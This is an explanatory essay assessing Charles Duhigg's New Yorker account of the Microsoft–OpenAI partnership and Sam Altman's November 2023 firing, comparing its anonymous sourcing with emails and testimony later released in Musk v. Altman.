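# Charles Duhigg's New Yorker account of Microsoft, OpenAI and Sam Altman's firing

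## What is the article, and whose accounts does it rest on?

"The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" is an article by the American journalist Charles Duhigg. The New Yorker published it online on 1 December 2023 and in print in the issue dated 11 December. Duhigg describes how Microsoft built products on the models of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and how the partnership nearly ended in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

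The article's main claim, made in a subtitle that Duhigg also prints on his own website, is that Microsoft and OpenAI had "honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely", and that OpenAI's board then "exploded all their carefully laid plans". Duhigg had months to look into whether the companies released AI to the public carefully, but two weeks to look into whether the board was to blame for upsetting their plans.

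Duhigg, a business reporter, worked at The New York Times, where his reporting earned Pulitzer recognition, and wrote the bestseller *The Power of Habit*. His earlier features for The New Yorker covered Amazon, the investors behind WeWork and a trend in stock-market listings.

### OpenAI, its board and its investor

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Large AI models need a great deal of computing power, and in March 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline, the organisation announced a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit that could take investors' money in exchange for a limited return. The nonprofit's directors also controlled this company, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

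OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority that removed Altman.

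Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. It had invested $1 billion in 2019, agreed to up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Duhigg gives the total as a reported $13 billion. Fortune (2023) explained at the time of the third investment that the companies depended on each other. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and data centres to run its models, and Microsoft wanted an edge over Google, Amazon and Meta. The investment also gave Microsoft some control. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, gave the limited partners a vote on "Major Decisions" in proportion to their contributions. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. GeekWire's examples of these decisions do not include hiring or firing a chief executive, so Microsoft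 had no say in Altman's firing.

The crisis lasted five days. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of the software executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who had served on the old board.

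### Six months of reporting and a fast rewrite

Duhigg had almost finished a different article when OpenAI fired Altman. In a short question-and-answer piece in The New Yorker, he said he had spent six months inside Microsoft and OpenAI when, on the Friday before Thanksgiving, "someone within Microsoft" called and told him to look at the internet. He described a "week-and-a-half sprint" to find out what had happened and rewrite the whole story. NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage*, a newsletter notice from the day of publication, gives the same sequence. Its author told readers that Duhigg's article was not really about the firing, "but of course, you have to start somewhere".

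The join between the news of the firing and the rest of the article is easy to see. Duhigg opens with an OpenAI executive telephoning Microsoft to warn that the board will announce Altman's dismissal within twenty minutes. He then goes back several years to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and his rise from a poor childhood. Next he turns to the products, starting with GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers that Microsoft released on a limited basis in 2021. Within a year of going on sale at ten dollars a month, it was earning more than $100 million a year. He then covers the Office Copilots, assistants for Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs that run on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Duhigg watched a demonstration of the Word version that Microsoft arranged for him that autumn. *Articles about A.I. and meta-prompts; a Bed of Nails*, one reader's review, called the Thanksgiving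 drama the "news peg" for a history of the partnership, which seems about right.

The rewrite matters for judging the article because a reporter with ten days to explain a boardroom fight has to start with his existing sources. Duhigg had spent six months on Microsoft's products, so many of his sources were presumably at the company. He first heard about the firing from Microsoft, and perhaps some of his interpretation came from there too. In the question-and-answer piece, he said the episode had overturned the usual view that Microsoft was the lucky partner in the alliance: "OpenAI is lucky that Microsoft allied with them." He may be right, but Microsoft's executives would also have liked him to reach that conclusion.

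### Who speaks, and about what

The people who speak at length under their own names, chiefly Scott, are executives, and they mostly discuss making and releasing products. Murati describes OpenAI's side of the work. Nat Friedman speaks for GitHub, which he ran when it developed its Copilot, and Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, covers the testing of the Office tools. They know the work at first hand, but they are describing their own achievements, and most of the interviews date from the months when the story was still one of success. Their testimony is good evidence of what the companies did before a release, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

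Duhigg's account of the crisis relies on people he does not name. Some are at Microsoft, and they describe the mood of those days. They provide the nickname "Turkey-Shoot Clusterfuck" and the judgment that the board's decision was "mind-bogglingly stupid", which The Statesman repeated in its news report on the article. Others are close to the board or to Altman, and Duhigg identifies them only as familiar with one side's discussions or point of view. A reader can tell which side such a person speaks for, but not whether the person witnessed the events. Yet nearly everything in the article about the directors' reasons, chiefly their complaint that Altman played them off against one another, comes from these few sources.

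These accounts were valuable because the directors had told the public almost nothing beyond the phrase about candour in their statement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Not consistently candid*, written a few days after the article appeared, called it "the first direct insight" into the board's thinking since that statement. Marcus trusted the article's accuracy because of the magazine's reputation for fact-checking. Fact-checkers can confirm an anonymous source's words with the source, but the source may still have a stake in the story.

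A few other people appear briefly by name, including Altman and Toner. Toner is the only one of the four directors behind the firing whom Duhigg quotes directly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who once helped lead that work at Google, expresses some doubt from outside Microsoft and OpenAI.

Duhigg therefore tells most of the story of the crisis from Microsoft's side. He shows the opening telephone call from the receiving end, then stays with Nadella, who has "recovered from his shock", as he rings D'Angelo and presses him for details. Duhigg reports how Nadella felt and what D'Angelo told him, but not what D'Angelo was thinking. The weekend planning in the article, including three fallback plans, is Microsoft's. There is no comparable scene from the board's side. The article gives the directors' deliberations before 17 November only in retrospect, as summary and complaint.

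Where documents have since come out, they largely support the Microsoft scenes. GeekWire, citing court filings, reports that Murati called Nadella and Scott ten to fifteen minutes before the board told Altman. This fits Duhigg's opening and suggests that she was the executive he left unnamed there. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". According to the same filings, the directors had told Murati the night before, which people in Microsoft's offices could not have seen for themselves.

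The New Yorker returned to the firing in an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they talked to Altman and more than a hundred people close to him. They also had documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who co-founded the rival company Anthropic. By contrast, Duhigg's account of the board's side rests on a handful of people who talked within days of the event.

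### Kevin Scott in 2018, remembered and on paper

Interviews after the fact have a weakness even when the source is named, as Scott's part in the article shows. He spoke on the record about his own past, and some of his emails from the period are now public.

As Duhigg tells it, Scott was looking at AI startups when OpenAI stood out. In March 2018 he arranged to meet some of its employees, and he was "delighted" to find dozens of young people who had refused millions of dollars elsewhere. They were working eighteen-hour days for an organisation that promised its creations would not "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Duhigg's scene attributes the alliance to the idealism Scott shared with the employees. The quoted promise comes from OpenAI's charter, which the organisation published on 9 April 2018, the month after the meeting. The employees may well have talked in those terms already,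 but the sentence looks like something that Scott or Duhigg fitted to the memory later.

The emails became public mainly through Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. In the lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund. Before the trial, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and traced Microsoft's interest in OpenAI to well before Scott's visit. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella asked his staff why Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and Microsoft was not. The following August, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated $50 million worth of donated computing from Microsoft over three years. In November 2016, the companies announced that OpenAI would move its main work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

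Microsoft and OpenAI then disagreed over money. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Altman promised Nadella "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, an executive in the cloud division, said internally that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

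By January 2018 OpenAI was asking for a larger deal but had few supporters inside Microsoft, and Scott was not one of them. He complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a mere supply of the processors that AI models run on, and that this "isn't interesting for us at all". He worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. He also granted that its people were gaining credibility among AI researchers very quickly, but he doubted that this was worth the price.

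On 7 March, the same month as the delighted visit, Scott wrote to Nadella and others about OpenAI's plan for a commercial arm. OpenAI did not announce one until a year later. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he asked. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather talent in an open project so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email as evidence that Microsoft, before investing, knew what was happening to the nonprofit. GeekWire reports that Scott first addressed the email publicly when he testified.

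According to the written record, Google's lead changed Scott's mind about the money. In June 2019 he told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a "very good email that explains why I want us to do this". Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own models. Hood thought the cap on investors' profits was so high that it hardly mattered, and expected the real return to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure. A month later Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion.

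The scene in the article could still be accurate. Scott may have complained about OpenAI's terms in January and liked its staff in March, and admiring their idealism would have given him more reason to ask what the donors would think. In his deposition, Nadella gave another reason for investing: he and Scott had come to believe that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. But the emails change the explanation for the investment. They show that a negotiation failed before the meeting, and that a rival's lead and the prospect of cloud revenue came into play after the meeting but before Microsoft invested. People recounting a success tend to include the meeting that charmed them and leave out the negotiations. The emails also show that Scott noticed the strain between OpenAI's mission and its business plans sixteen months before the investment.

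The documents are slanted too. GeekWire warns that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses him of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's private journal. Scott's email about Google is less suspect, since it had already come out in the antitrust case against Google, to which Musk was not a party. The emails of January and March 2018 deserve more caution, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to file any enthusiastic note Scott may have written after meeting OpenAI's young staff.

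## What did Microsoft do when Altman was fired?

Duhigg writes that Microsoft's executives drew up three plans on the day of the firing and worked through them in order: support the interim chief executive, press for Altman's return, and hire Altman and his staff. Court papers and testimony confirm most of the events he describes. The order is less reliable, because Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman and his staff while it was still pressing for his return. The article also leaves out a long text exchange in which Microsoft's leaders vetted candidates for OpenAI's next board.

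### The first hours

According to Duhigg, the warning call from OpenAI interrupted a regular meeting between Nadella and his top executives at around 11:30 on Friday morning. The Wealth Advisor reports that Nadella gave a similar account at the trial in May 2026, testifying that someone had pulled him out of a meeting with the news. After the call, Duhigg writes, Nadella rang D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything improper. D'Angelo said no, gave him the phrase about candour that the board was about to publish, and would not say more. It seemed to Nadella that the directors had kept their plan from him so that he could not warn Altman.

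Nadella next called Scott, who, according to the article, had "already heard the news, which was spreading fast". Murati had already called Scott too, as he confirmed in an email to colleagues that Sunday. Indian Television's *Why Sam Altman was fired* (2026) reprints the email in full.

The two men then set up a video call with other executives. They asked whether the directors had acted because they worried that OpenAI was releasing products too fast. Nobody knew, and they then discussed what Microsoft could do.

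### Three plans and the pressure behind them

Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, so every plan depended on some other kind of pressure.

Microsoft's Plan A was to support Murati in public and work with her to get the board to reverse its decision, or at least explain it. That Friday, Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed "to Mira and the team" and had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need". The statement was meant to calm customers, but it also signalled to OpenAI's directors that Microsoft could carry on with the existing technology whatever they did. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella made a similar point to the jury, saying "We have agency" and that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology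 if OpenAI had imploded.

Plan A failed because Murati could find out very little. The directors had sworn her to silence when they told her their decision, and took her promise to mean that she would support them or at least not resist. She and other senior people at OpenAI then objected internally. Staff sent the directors pointed questions and got few replies. People familiar with the board's thinking told Duhigg that the directors felt bound by confidentiality and "had limited bandwidth to engage with anyone, including Microsoft". On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to all staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. If anything, his message made the board's silence harder to understand, and Microsoft's executives moved on from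 Plan A.

Under Plan B, Microsoft would use its position as an investor to get Altman reappointed and replace directors. Duhigg singles out one source of leverage, the billions of dollars that Microsoft had pledged to OpenAI but not yet paid, though he never describes anyone threatening to withhold them. In his account, Nadella discusses Altman's return with Murati and keeps asking how the board plans to regain the employees' trust, while Murati and her colleagues, "with support from Microsoft", push the directors to resign. Perhaps nobody had to mention the money, because the directors knew that OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres. Some of the directors agreed to leave if they found their replacements acceptable, and they indicated that Altman might return, but not as chief executive or with a board seat.

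How hard Nadella pushed is still disputed. A person close to the Friday call told Duhigg that the plan was to "put some adults in charge and get back to what we had". McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, recalled the same wish. In a deposition quoted from CNBC's report in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, she said that "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been". Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both can be true, since a large investor can make his wishes clear without demanding anything, but Nadella's company was on trial, which gave him good reason to insist on the distinction. A Microsoft insider and a dismissed director agree about what he wanted, which is fairly strong evidence for Duhigg's version of Plan B.

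The directors triggered Plan C on Sunday, when they asked Murati to meet them alone and told her that they had secretly recruited a new chief executive. That night Nadella invited Altman and Brockman to lead a research lab inside Microsoft. Murati and her colleagues wrote the staff letter, whose signatories threatened to join "the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" unless the directors stepped down and reinstated both men. Scott replied on X that Microsoft had a role for each signatory that "matches your compensation". He told colleagues that some people on X had called him an asshole for it, adding "fair enough".

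Scott's offer mattered because it lowered the financial cost of carrying out the threat. OpenAI's employees stood to lose their salaries and their stakes in a very valuable company if they walked out, and Microsoft was promising to make up at least the pay. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. She said it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Duhigg wrote that Plan C and the threatened departures were enough to make the board relent, and Toner, who was one of the directors who relented, agrees.

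Microsoft kept Plan B open when it turned to Plan C. On Monday Nadella promised changes to OpenAI's governance, saying that "surprises are bad", as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. In the statement announcing that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft, Nadella had also said he looked forward to getting to know Shear, OpenAI's new chief executive.

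### A subsidiary ready by Saturday night

The texts that GeekWire found in the court filings begin at 7:42 on Saturday morning, when Nadella asked Altman to call him and added, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence", and could file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith said Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

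In Duhigg's timeline, Plan C was still a day away. His chronology isn't exactly wrong, since he reports that the executives thought of all three plans on Friday and writes that Nadella "formally" invited Altman on Sunday, which leaves room for an earlier informal offer. But he presents each plan as a response to the failure of the last, which makes hiring Altman look like something the directors brought on themselves by choosing Shear. In fact, Altman knew on Saturday evening, while his return to OpenAI was still under discussion, that Microsoft was ready to set up a company for him. That must have made it easier for him to hold out for the top job.

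The documents also cast doubt on how much Microsoft liked Plan C. Duhigg reports that the people on the Friday call thought all three options were strong, and that under Plan C Microsoft would own whatever the newcomers invented, "potentially a big windfall". He does not give a price, but Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested shares and nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Nadella said the move "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave and "go to our competition".

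At the trial, Nadella said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News. An unnamed Microsoft executive told Duhigg that OpenAI's people had been ready to choose Microsoft because it was "the safest place" for their work, and that this was "a huge validation" of Microsoft's system. Some of them may have felt that way, but Microsoft had also offered to match their pay because Nadella expected recruiters to hire them away.

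### The texts about the new board

On Tuesday 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Duhigg says Plan B included replacing board members, and that "more established figures" joined at the end, but he doesn't mention Microsoft's executives having any part in considering the names.

The court first released the thread with most of the names blacked out. GeekWire describes a fuller version that emerged through Nadella's testimony. Scott's "strong strong no" was for Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and investor, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had served on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he objected to both Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Nadella's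 suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Scott offered a long list of technology executives and jokingly suggested himself.

Musk's lawyers treated the thread as proof that Microsoft had undue influence over a charity. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that a for-profit giant was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". The lawyers also asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. He answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed the maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Bret Taylor, now the chairman, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed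 the new ones.

Toberoff's version goes too far, since Microsoft could evidently lose an argument about a director. Altman proposed the eventual board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and Smith objected to Summers, whom he called "so mercurial" and "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board. But Altman would hardly have asked whether Microsoft could live with Summers if he had been free to disregard its views, and the directors who could in theory have ignored Nadella were facing the loss of nearly all their staff to his company. Greene and Gordon were rejected for a reason to do with Microsoft's competitors, which is also awkward for Microsoft, because a nonprofit looking for independent directors might have seen some distance from its largest investor as an advantage.

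Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his complaint, and the judge agreed. Because of that finding, the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

### What Microsoft's leaders thought had happened

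Scott had formed a theory of the firing by 7:31 on Sunday morning, when he emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications. Nadella, Smith and Hood were among the other recipients. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), from a newsletter that publishes messages from public records, identifies the email as a document from Musk v. Altman.

Scott blamed Sutskever, who he said had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" for two reasons. The first was competition for computing power. OpenAI had a research side, which trained new models, and an applied side, which ran ChatGPT and sold access to the models. As the products succeeded, they took more of the staff and GPUs, and the researchers resented waiting for machines. Scott thought they were wrong to resent this, because without the products OpenAI would have had far fewer GPUs to share. He had seen the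 same quarrel everywhere he had worked, and he thought Altman was doing the only reasonable thing by trying to get more computing power for everyone.

The other reason was personal. Jakub Pachocki, who had once worked for Sutskever, was making the breakthroughs, and Altman had promoted him to lead the main research on new models. Scott believed that Sutskever had "had a very, very hard time with this", especially because Pachocki was solving a problem on which Sutskever had made little progress for years.

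Scott wrote that in an ordinary company, an employee who loses such an argument accepts the decision or quits. But Sutskever sat on the board, and Scott thought the other directors were easy to persuade. Two of them were "effective altruism folks", followers of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Scott caricatured them as wanting "an infinite bag of money" to build advanced AI "just to study and ponder". He wrote that none of the directors had enough experience running things to see that firing Altman would make their concerns worse.

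Scott's email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leadership believed while planning, but much weaker evidence of why the board acted. Scott called it "our best understanding". He takes Altman's side on every point and cites no conversation with any of the four directors. At the trial, Sutskever gave a different motive, saying he had feared for OpenAI's survival: "I simply cared for it, and I didn't want it to be destroyed". The email also doesn't mention the complaints about Altman's conduct that Sutskever set out in memos to the board. Those complaints could be valid even if Sutskever also resented a colleague's promotion.

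Scott is the main character in Duhigg's article, but his theory isn't in it. Duhigg mentions neither Pachocki nor the contest for GPUs. He may never have heard the theory, or he may have found it too partial to print. Either way, his account of the directors' motives comes from people who knew their thinking, so at least on this subject he didn't simply pass on Microsoft's view.

Nadella still held a similar view two and a half years later. He testified that the directors never gave him a specific reason beyond the line about candour, which "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so heavily invested in OpenAI. He suspected jealousy or poor communication and called the episode "amateur city". His complaint about the missing explanation matches Duhigg's account of the call to D'Angelo, though Nadella may well be the source of both. His suspicion of jealousy is weak support for Scott's theory,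 because he had received Scott's email at the time.

### "The best possible outcome"

Duhigg reports that Microsoft's executives came to see Altman's return as the best possible outcome, better than Plan C, which could have brought lawsuits and government intervention. Meyer (2023) had already reached that verdict in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, published on 22 November, the day after OpenAI announced the deal. Duhigg adds that Microsoft had gained a nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board, "giving it greater influence without attracting regulatory scrutiny".

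The scrutiny began a week later, on 8 December 2023, when Britain's competition regulator asked for views on whether the partnership amounted to a merger. Microsoft's observer seat on the board let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress that Microsoft no longer needed one. By then it was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* (2024) reported in February that the company had committed to a "broad array of AI partnerships", and that Smith thought Microsoft could not win at AI alone.

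The regulator's interest also drew attention to what Microsoft owned. Duhigg writes that it had "effectively received a forty-nine-per-cent stake" in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and elsewhere that it "owned nearly half" of it. Shaw said that December that Microsoft owned no portion of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. Shaw was right about the legal form, and Duhigg partly concedes this with the word "effectively." The sums were still large. In January 2023, according to GeekWire, Smith had told Microsoft's board to expect a capped return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, with the cap rising by 20% a year from 2025. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

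Microsoft first got ordinary shares in OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which may make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent because Microsoft could still veto changes to OpenAI's structure, and new funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion. GeekWire reports that a preliminary agreement set Microsoft's share at 32.5%, which fell to 27% as new investors came in. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

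The 2025 deal also removed a risk similar to the one that had caught Nadella unprepared in 2023. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Now an independent panel must make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 regardless.

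In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held 26%, with the company valued at $852 billion. That would make Microsoft's share worth about $230 billion. The percentages may be slightly out of date, since testimony at the trial valued the foundation's holding at just under $200 billion, and 26% of $852 billion is about $220 billion. GeekWire reports that the companies amended their partnership shortly before Nadella testified, so Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a reported total of $38 billion.

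## Why, according to the article, did the board fire Altman?

According to Duhigg, the four directors fired Altman because they believed he had lied to them and that they could not supervise a chief executive they didn't trust. Duhigg gives one detailed example, Altman's attempt in the autumn of 2023 to remove Helen Toner from the board. Several of the people involved have since confirmed the directors' distrust under oath. They also trace the firing back to complaints from Sutskever and Murati, which Duhigg doesn't mention.

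### A statement and then silence

The directors' only public reason for firing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not say what they thought he had hidden or shaded, and people guessed at a crime. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board, told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their 2026 New Yorker investigation that he had called around looking for "embezzlement, or sexual harassment" and found nothing. Farrow and Marantz write that the directors said no more publicly because of legal advice.

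Duhigg writes that when OpenAI's staff asked for examples, the directors would not even cite Altman's campaign against Toner. They felt bound by confidentiality, but Duhigg doesn't explain what they were keeping confidential. Sutskever's later testimony suggests they were protecting their sources. Much of the evidence against Altman had come from Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, and detailed examples might have exposed her and anyone else who had complained. Whatever the reason, their silence left Altman's supporters free to describe the firing as a coup, and for two weeks hardly anyone outside the board heard its side.

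### How Altman tried to remove Toner

Duhigg's unnamed sources gave a much more specific account than the public statement did. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". It also praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot until ChatGPT was out. Altman confronted Toner about the paper, and she defended herself, but she later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

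Altman then spoke to other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. "He'd play them off against each other", a person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg, by "lying about what other people thought". The person said such things had been happening for years.

The accusation is about how Altman tried to get Toner removed. If he told one director that another already agreed, he was inventing support, and a director who believed him might have given way for fear of being the last to object. Altman was entitled to want Toner gone, as plenty of chief executives would object to a director who publicly compared their company unfavourably with a competitor.

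A person familiar with Altman's perspective told Duhigg that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted in the way he tried to get a board member [Toner] removed", but denied trying to manipulate the board. The same person described the arguments as "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and said some directors did not know business norms and found their responsibilities daunting.

Duhigg doesn't identify the directors whom Altman supposedly misrepresented. According to notes by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who followed the affair closely on the forum LessWrong, the New York Times reported on 9 December that Altman had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

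Sutskever's position was less clear. In a deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025, he called Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" as a director and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her removal with Altman and said that "at least at one point, I expressed support". So if Altman told the other directors that Sutskever supported removing her, that may have been true at the time. Altman could have started with one colleague's real support and exaggerated the rest, which would explain why he remembers being clumsy while the directors remember him lying.

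### How Duhigg judges the directors

The directors' case went beyond the Toner affair. Another person aware of their thinking told Duhigg that nobody could make sure AI benefits everyone, as the mission required, without being able to "hold the C.E.O. accountable". This is a serious argument, because OpenAI's directors oversaw the company part-time and relied on Altman, who ran it every day, for much of what they knew about it. If they could not trust what he told them, they had little practical power to protect the mission.

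None of these statements can safely be credited to Toner or McCauley. Duhigg quotes Toner by name once, when she tells him that the board's focus "was to fulfill our obligation to OpenAI's mission". He names McCauley only in a list of the four directors who discussed removing Altman, and attributes no particular complaint to her.

Duhigg reports the directors' argument fairly, but his own wording goes against them. He writes that some directors found Altman "manipulative and conniving", qualities he says are common among technology chief executives but rankled with people from academia or nonprofits. Toner had that kind of background, but D'Angelo ran a technology company, Sutskever had helped found OpenAI, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

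Later Duhigg writes that it is hard to say whether the directors were more terrified of "sentient computers or of Altman going rogue", and that they "decided to go rogue themselves". He calls the firing an "uprising", undertaken in the "misguided faith" that Microsoft would accept it. The faith was certainly misguided, but "uprising" implies a rebellion against superiors, and the directors were Altman's superiors. They were using a power that OpenAI's structure gave them for this purpose. Duhigg quotes Margaret Mitchell making that point, that the board "was literally doing its job", near the end of the article, after he has told the story as a mutiny.

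### Dislike, or a fight for control?

Duhigg was blunter in the question-and-answer piece that The New Yorker ran alongside the article. He said the directors "just disliked [Altman] and felt they were being manipulated by him", and "struck back by firing him". He called this "the most human of problems". This account is weaker than the one in his article because it omits the argument about accountability and explains the firing only by the directors' hurt feelings.

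Gwern read the same article and concluded instead that it had confirmed that Altman's "attempted coup was the cause of the hasty firing". Gwern had already explained the supposed coup in a comment that the software developer Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November. The board had shrunk to six people, who could not agree on new members. Altman had his own vote and Brockman's, and thought he had Sutskever's, which made three out of six. Without Toner, he would have had a majority of three out of five. He could then have appointed her replacement and further members of his choice until he permanently controlled the only body that could dismiss him.

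This reading explains more than dislike does, chiefly why the directors acted so fast and told nobody. It also makes the firing look like self-defence. But other LessWrong users objected that a vote to remove Toner would have tied three to three even with Sutskever on Altman's side. Once Sutskever had changed sides, she was safe by four to two, so the directors could have taken their time. Gwern replied that neither side wanted a formal vote, since calling one would have meant admitting that they were at war, and that Altman was using the paper to get Toner out without one. That is plausible, but it's an inference about what Altman privately intended.

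Duhigg's text confirms less than Gwern thought. He introduces the Toner affair with "for example", and his source describes it as one incident among years of them. Duhigg never writes that it set off the firing. By 9 December The Washington Post had also reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had complained to the board about Altman that autumn, and Gwern noted that these complaints did not concern Toner. In his deposition, Sutskever gave a less dramatic reason for the rushed process, saying that "the board was inexperienced".

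The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI*, his commentary on that deposition, attributes the firing to both causes. He thinks Sutskever and Murati had very good reasons of their own to move against Altman, and that their complaints combined with Altman's attempt to oust Toner by lying. This fits the evidence better than Duhigg's reading or Gwern's. The attempt to remove Toner probably helped determine when the directors acted, and it gave them a fresh example of what the executives were describing.

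### What Toner and McCauley said later

Toner and McCauley gave their own accounts in May 2024. They argued in a joint article in The Economist that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves, and Toner gave more detail in a podcast interview with Bilawal Sidhu. She repeated the central charge in Duhigg's article, saying, as Quartz reported, that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed after the paper came out.

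Her support for Duhigg's version carries less weight because the podcast and the article may repeat the same account. She told Sidhu that the four directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would do everything in his power "to undermine the board" once he had any inkling of it. Duhigg's unnamed source, who had used almost the same words, may have been one of the four or someone who had talked to them.

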